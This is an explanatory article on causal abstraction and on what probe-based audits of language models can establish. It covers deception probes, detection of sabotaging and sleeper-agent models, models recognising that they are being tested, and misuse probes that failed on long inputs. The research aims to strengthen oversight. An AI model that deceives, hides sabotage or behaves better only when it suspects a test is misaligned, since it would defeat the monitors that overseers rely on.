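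The same tracing could test a link between concepts by checking whether the features that represent rain contribute to a later wetness readout. Each contribution would again need to be split into the part that reaches the probe directly and the part that passes through later components.

### Causal abstraction

Interchange interventions can test a single arrow or a whole causal graph. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if every intervention on the algorithm's variables has a matching intervention on the network with the same result. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not show where the network stores each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable a separate part of the network.

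A concept rarely has its own dedicated neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, which converts the activations into new coordinates. They replace one coordinate of a base text's activations with its value from a source text, convert the result back, and run the rest of the network. *Distributed alignment search* trains the map so that the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

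Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this agreement is uninformative if the map can be any invertible function, because under five assumptions any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output. The others are that the set of inputs is countable, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in order, and that the network solves the task.

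In a simplified example, one new coordinate holds the algorithm's variable, such as rain, and the rest identify the text. A rainy text might be (1, text 17) and a dry one (0, text 18). Copying rain from the first to the second gives (1, text 18), a combination that no text produces. The map is free to translate that combination back into any unused activation, including one that happens to make the network give the predicted answer. It can choose an activation separately for every such combination, as a lookup table would.

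Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They tested models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With a flexible nonlinear map, even Pythia models with random, untrained weights agreed perfectly with an algorithm for this task. Agreement was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data. Testing on new inputs therefore offers some protection, although the theorem does not require a map to work on them.

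A linear map cannot treat each combination separately. If it copies a single coordinate, it always changes the activations in the same way:

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + h\,\big(w\cdot(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})\big), \qquad w\cdot h = 1 .$$

The map amounts to a probe w, which reads the concept, paired with a steering vector h, which writes it. These two vectors determine the result of every swap. In the same experiments, linear maps agreed closely with the algorithm only after the model had learned the task.

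A linear map can still pair the wrong vectors. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no effect on anything. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. In a simplified version, the activations are (gender, number), with "the man" at (−1, −1) and "the woman" at (1, −1). The vectors w = (1, 0) and h = (1, 1) satisfy w·h = 1. Copying gender from "the woman" into "the man" adds 2h = (2, 2) and gives (1, 1), so the verb becomes plural. From this test, one would conclude that gender determines the verb's number, although the model never uses gender for that. Distributed alignment search with linear maps found features like this in real language models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

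The remedy is to choose both vectors without looking at the effect under test. Fitting a probe to labels gives w, and averaging the difference in activations between sentences that differ only in gender gives h, which here is (1, 0). The swap then gives (1, −1), and the verb stays singular. Auditors who fix their probes and steering vectors in advance are less likely to make this error than those who search for the direction with the strongest effect.

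Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that a concept changes the activations in the same direction, and by the same amount per unit, in every text. If the network represents rain along a curve, or in different directions in different contexts, a linear test may wrongly indicate that the network does not use the concept. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no pretrained large language model was known to use a concept in nonlinear form, although researchers had found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

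The restriction does not limit how one concept can depend on another. Rain and wetness can each have a linear readout while the layers between them compute wetness as any function of rain. Editing rain by different amounts would still reveal the shape of that function.

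## What probe-based audits can conclude

Several AI companies now run linear probes on their models, mostly as alarms, which only have to go off at the right times. Auditors often have to answer harder questions, such as why a model behaved safely in a test and whether it would also behave safely in other settings.

### Probes in current use

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe the usual probe as a logistic regression that converts a weighted sum of one layer's activations into a probability. They also tried giving the model a written description of what to look for before applying the probe. In a post summarising the paper, they report that this worked better than only asking the model or only probing it, but required extra computation for every check.

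Some of the most detailed error rates are for probes that detect misuse, such as requests for help with weapons. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a newsletter that reviews research papers, describes two such systems, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both run a probe that takes little compute on all traffic and send only the suspicious cases to a language model to check. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and averages its score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger it. It escalates about 5.5% of exchanges, and the complete system refuses 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the previous system. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone, because their errors were only partly correlated.

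OpenAI uses activation probes to monitor its own models for misbehaviour. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the probes as "layer 0" of its internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation and a human response. According to *Rogue AI Agents*, a forum post, the probes check every token the monitored model produces.

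Probes have detected deception well in experiments. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged this insufficient for a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms for every real case, which is one reason to follow the probe with a second check.

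The sleeper-agent detector that Barez and colleagues describe was highly accurate at finding hidden aims, but it was tested on models whose hidden policy the researchers had installed themselves. Auditors can also look for hidden aims without reading activations. In one blind exercise covered by *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work related to the company. A human auditor, helped by an automated agent, identified all three and cleared two harmless models. The agent alone flagged only the model whose sabotage was most blatant.

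Recent work on whether a model recognises a test also uses methods other than linear probes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions mentioned a test in cases where the model's output did not. They checked these findings with other methods. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related tool, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Such descriptions are easier to read than a probe score, but they are the same sort of evidence because they show at most what information the activations contain.

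Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the tools are more urgently needed because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for an outside reader to check. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

### Four claims an audit can make

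An auditor who has a probe for "this is a test" could make any of four claims:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is present | The activations contain "this is a test" | A probe that predicts the label better than the prompt's wording does |
| It affects behaviour | Recognising a test makes the model behave more safely | An edit to the concept, with controls, that changes behaviour |
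| It acts through another concept | Recognition works by making the model expect a grade | The same edit, with the expected grade held at its unedited value |
| Removing it would change behaviour in use | The released model would be less safe without recognition | Edits on prompts like those in real use |

Probes alone can support only the claim that the concept is present, and even that takes more than a high score.

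### How to read a probe score

A probe can score well because the wording of the prompt gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with two others. The *floor* is the best score achievable from some simple description of the input, such as word counts. The *ceiling* is the best score achievable from the whole input. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and calculates how much of it the probe recovers:

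$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} .$$

A probe that explains 60% of a concept's variance (R² = 0.6) covers a quarter of the range between the floor and the ceiling if those are 0.5 and 0.9, but five sixths of it if they are 0.1 and 0.7.

Garg calculated floors for several well-known probes of language models and of the network trained on Othello. The scores here are accuracies, and the ceiling is 1:

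| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| A user's age, gender, education and economic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Truth, after training on number comparisons and testing on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The user-attribute probes scored barely better than a classifier given only the text. The conversations were role-played to reveal those attributes, so the result does not establish whether the model represents them. The truth probe is more convincing because it worked on translations, where it could not rely on the wording of number comparisons.

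A falling score can be just as misleading, because it doesn't always mean that the representation got worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, which requires inferring how much the true effect varies from study to study. When random error began to dominate the data, the score of a probe for one of the quantities needed fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the transformers' prediction errors rose at least twelvefold. The data had become less informative, so the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so the representation was about as good as before.

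Nobody can calculate the true ceiling for language models, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only make the recovered share look smaller. The floor depends on which simple description the auditor chooses, so Garg recommends choosing it before seeing the probe scores, or reporting several. A score at the floor isn't evidence that a concept is absent, since a network may well represent something that the text also makes obvious.

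The floor matters a great deal for a test-recognition probe. Suppose the probe is 95% accurate and a classifier given only the prompt's style is 93% accurate. With a ceiling of 1, the probe recovers 29% of the headroom above this floor (0.02/0.07). Most of what it detects could be style, which may affect behaviour by itself.

### Does recognising a test make the model safer?

Suppose an auditor runs a model on 1,000 prompts and has a perfect probe for "this is a test". The numbers are invented:

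| | Safe responses | Unsafe responses | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts that trigger recognition | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 500 prompts that don't | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| All prompts | 825 | 175 | 82.5% |

The model may behave better because it recognises a test. If so, suppressing recognition should reduce the safe rate to 70% on all prompts and raise the number of unsafe responses from 175 to 300.

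But the style of the prompts could explain the same numbers. Perhaps half of the prompts describe tidy, artificial scenarios, and this style both triggers recognition and separately leads to careful answers. Suppressing recognition would then leave the safe rate at 82.5%.

Both explanations produce exactly the same table. More prompts of the same kind would not help, and neither would a better probe, since this one is already perfect. (A real probe's errors would make matters worse, because noise and mixing can create or hide a link.)

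The auditor could make progress without an edit if some prompts had the artificial style but didn't trigger recognition. On those prompts, the safe rate should be 70% if recognition causes the safe behaviour and 95% if style does. This only works if the auditor has thought of the right feature of the prompts, and such prompts may be rare. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). At that rate, only 20 of 500 prompts across all styles would not trigger recognition. A safe rate of 70% measured on 20 prompts has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

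A more direct test is to edit the activations to suppress recognition and run the model again. With 200 edited and 200 unedited runs, the difference between 70% and 82.5% would be about three standard errors, so the experiment can be small. It needs controls, such as equally large edits that don't affect recognition.

An intermediate safe rate, such as 77.5%, could mean that recognition and style both matter, or that the edit removed only part of the recognition. If the rate does not change, style may be the real cause, or the network may store recognition somewhere the edit did not reach.

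Suppose the edit does reduce the rate to 70%, and the auditor wants to claim that recognition works by making the model expect a grade. To test this, the auditor suppresses recognition again but resets "this will be graded" to its unedited value at a later layer. If the safe rate returns to 82.5%, the effect passes through the expected grade. If it stays at 70%, recognition must work in some other way. This test requires steering vectors that don't mix the two concepts. If the vector for an expected grade also contains some recognition, resetting the grade will restore some of the recognition that the auditor removed, and the effect will seem to pass through the grade when it may not.

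### Stating what a study can identify

Joshi and colleagues argue that studies of model internals should specify three things: the quantity they want to estimate (the "estimand"), the interventions they use or would need, and the explanations their evidence cannot tell apart (the "equivalence class"). In the example, the estimand is the safe rate with recognition suppressed, and the intervention is a particular edit at a particular layer. The readouts are equally consistent with recognition, style and any mixture of the two. A successful edit rules out the explanation based on style alone.

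Pearl's "ladder" separates claims about association, intervention and counterfactuals. For example, if a layer's activations predict refusals, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that they are *the* mechanism for refusal, because other parts of the network might be able to produce it too. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse one particular harmful request.

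Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic about the effect of an edit, because someone with full access to a network can run the same prompt twice with the same random seed, once with the edit and once without, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. It remains uncertain whether the concept caused any difference between the runs, because the edit may have removed something besides recognition.

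A review of the literature found that 53.5% of 185 claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. Most of these were one step above their evidence on the ladder, typically describing an intervention as if it had revealed the whole mechanism. The review put 12.4% of all claims two steps too high, such as a probe result reported as "the model encodes X". The average share of claims that could be read as too strong was 64% in papers on circuits (groups of components that carry out a task) and 35% in applied work.

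The annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, working under human oversight. Seven models that repeated the task with fixed instructions put the share of such claims between 34% and 66%. The definitions also conflict, since the review treats "encodes" as a claim at the top of the ladder, while Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as only a claim of association. By the checklist's standard, some of the two-step gaps would disappear. The review shows that readers can easily interpret such wording differently, which is a good reason for an audit to avoid it, but the percentages depend heavily on the coding rules.

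Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask researchers to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. They also ask researchers to number their assumptions in the main text, test at least one or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They borrow this practice from economics, where researchers disagree about assumptions but are expected to state them.

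Studies that combine probing with edits commonly assume that the concept is concentrated in a small part of the activations, that the edit removes all of it, and that the measured behaviour reflects the concept. All three assumptions matter in the test-recognition example. A rate of safe responses that stays at 82.5% after suppression is evidence that style explains the behaviour only if the edit actually removed recognition.

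Lin and Liu looked for such statements in ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to them. Six papers discussed some assumptions, none contained a full test that could have proved one wrong, and three included a partial check. Five papers used a good validation score, such as a large effect from an edit, to support a causal claim without saying why the score would justify it, and three more did so in part. One person coded the ten papers, which were not a random sample. A second audit of 30 papers, by two coders, also found no dedicated sections, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues. They could hardly have found such a section, so the main evidence is the first ten papers.

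Researchers may paste in the same list of assumptions every time. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could fail in the particular study.

### When a good prediction is enough

Some researchers prefer to judge a method by whether it works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now works directly on problems that matter for safety and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which stand in for the real goal and give quick feedback. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes that it is being tested as one of the cases that motivated this view.

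On the pragmatic view, a probe used for monitoring only needs to predict well. Joshi and colleagues partly agree. They list the kind of identification each task needs, and binary classification needs the weakest kind. A monitor needs some weighted sum that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones, but it does not have to separate harm from every other concept.

Their objection is that good performance on the proxy task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that predict the same good performance on the proxy but failure at the real goal.

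The test-recognition example shows where the line falls. Suppose that in real use only 5% of prompts have the artificial style, and that these are the only ones that trigger recognition. Whether recognition or style causes the safe behaviour, the expected safe rate is

$$0.05 \times 95\% + 0.95 \times 70\% = 71.25\% .$$

Someone who only wants this forecast doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because style and recognition still go together.

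But suppose half of the prompts in use have the artificial style, and all of them visibly involve live customer accounts, so none trigger recognition. The safe rate is then 70% if recognition is the cause and 82.5% if style is. Test data in which recognition and style always occur together cannot show which forecast is right. Such data also cannot predict the effect of training the model to stop recognising tests, since that would also separate recognition from style.

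According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a standard misuse probe that Google DeepMind trained on short inputs missed 99% of attacks in long ones. The probe averaged its score over all tokens, so a short harmful passage made little difference in a long text. When the developers changed it to use the highest average in any window of ten tokens, it missed only 3%, without any training on long inputs. This supports the pragmatists, because the developers only had to test the probe on long inputs and understand how it computed its score, and didn't need a causal graph of the model's concepts.

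That approach works when developers can collect examples from the new conditions and label them correctly. It also helps if the probe only selects cases for closer review, since some mistakes then do little harm. Misuse monitoring comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because people can write harmful requests and recognise them. Hidden aims are much harder to monitor, because researchers have to build their own deceptive or sabotaging models to test a probe, and a model that acquired an aim by accident might represent it differently. Monitoring for hidden aims therefore involves a shift in conditions from the start, and a low error rate on the constructed models is weak evidence that the probe would detect an aim acquired by accident.

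### What an audit report should state

Combining the seven-point checklist of Joshi and colleagues with the proposals of Lin and Liu and of Garg gives a fairly short list:

1. **The claim and its target quantity.** For example, the claim might be that recognition affects safe behaviour, and the quantity the safe rate with recognition suppressed.
2. **The probe.** The report should give the layer, the tokens, the source of the labels, and the rates of false alarms and misses. It should also say which texts produced those rates and how common real cases are likely to be.
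3. **The floor and ceiling.** The report should describe the text-only baseline, say whether the auditor chose it before seeing the scores, and say how the auditor estimated the ceiling.
4. **The edits.** These need a location, a direction and a size, along with the results of the control edits. If there were no edits, the report should not use words such as "uses", "drives" or "because".
5. **The explanations that remain.** Prompt style belongs here unless the auditor has ruled it out.
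6. **The assumptions.** The auditor should say which of them were tested and what result would overturn the conclusion.
7. **The scope.** This covers the model version, the kinds of prompt and the conditions that the auditor varied.

With readouts alone, the auditor in the example could report that the model responded safely to 95% of the prompts that triggered recognition and 70% of the others, and that either recognition or prompt style could explain the difference. If suppressing recognition then reduced the overall safe rate to 70%, and the control edits did not, the auditor could add that recognition makes the model safer on these prompts. To make a claim about the released model, the auditor would need to run the same experiment on prompts from real use.
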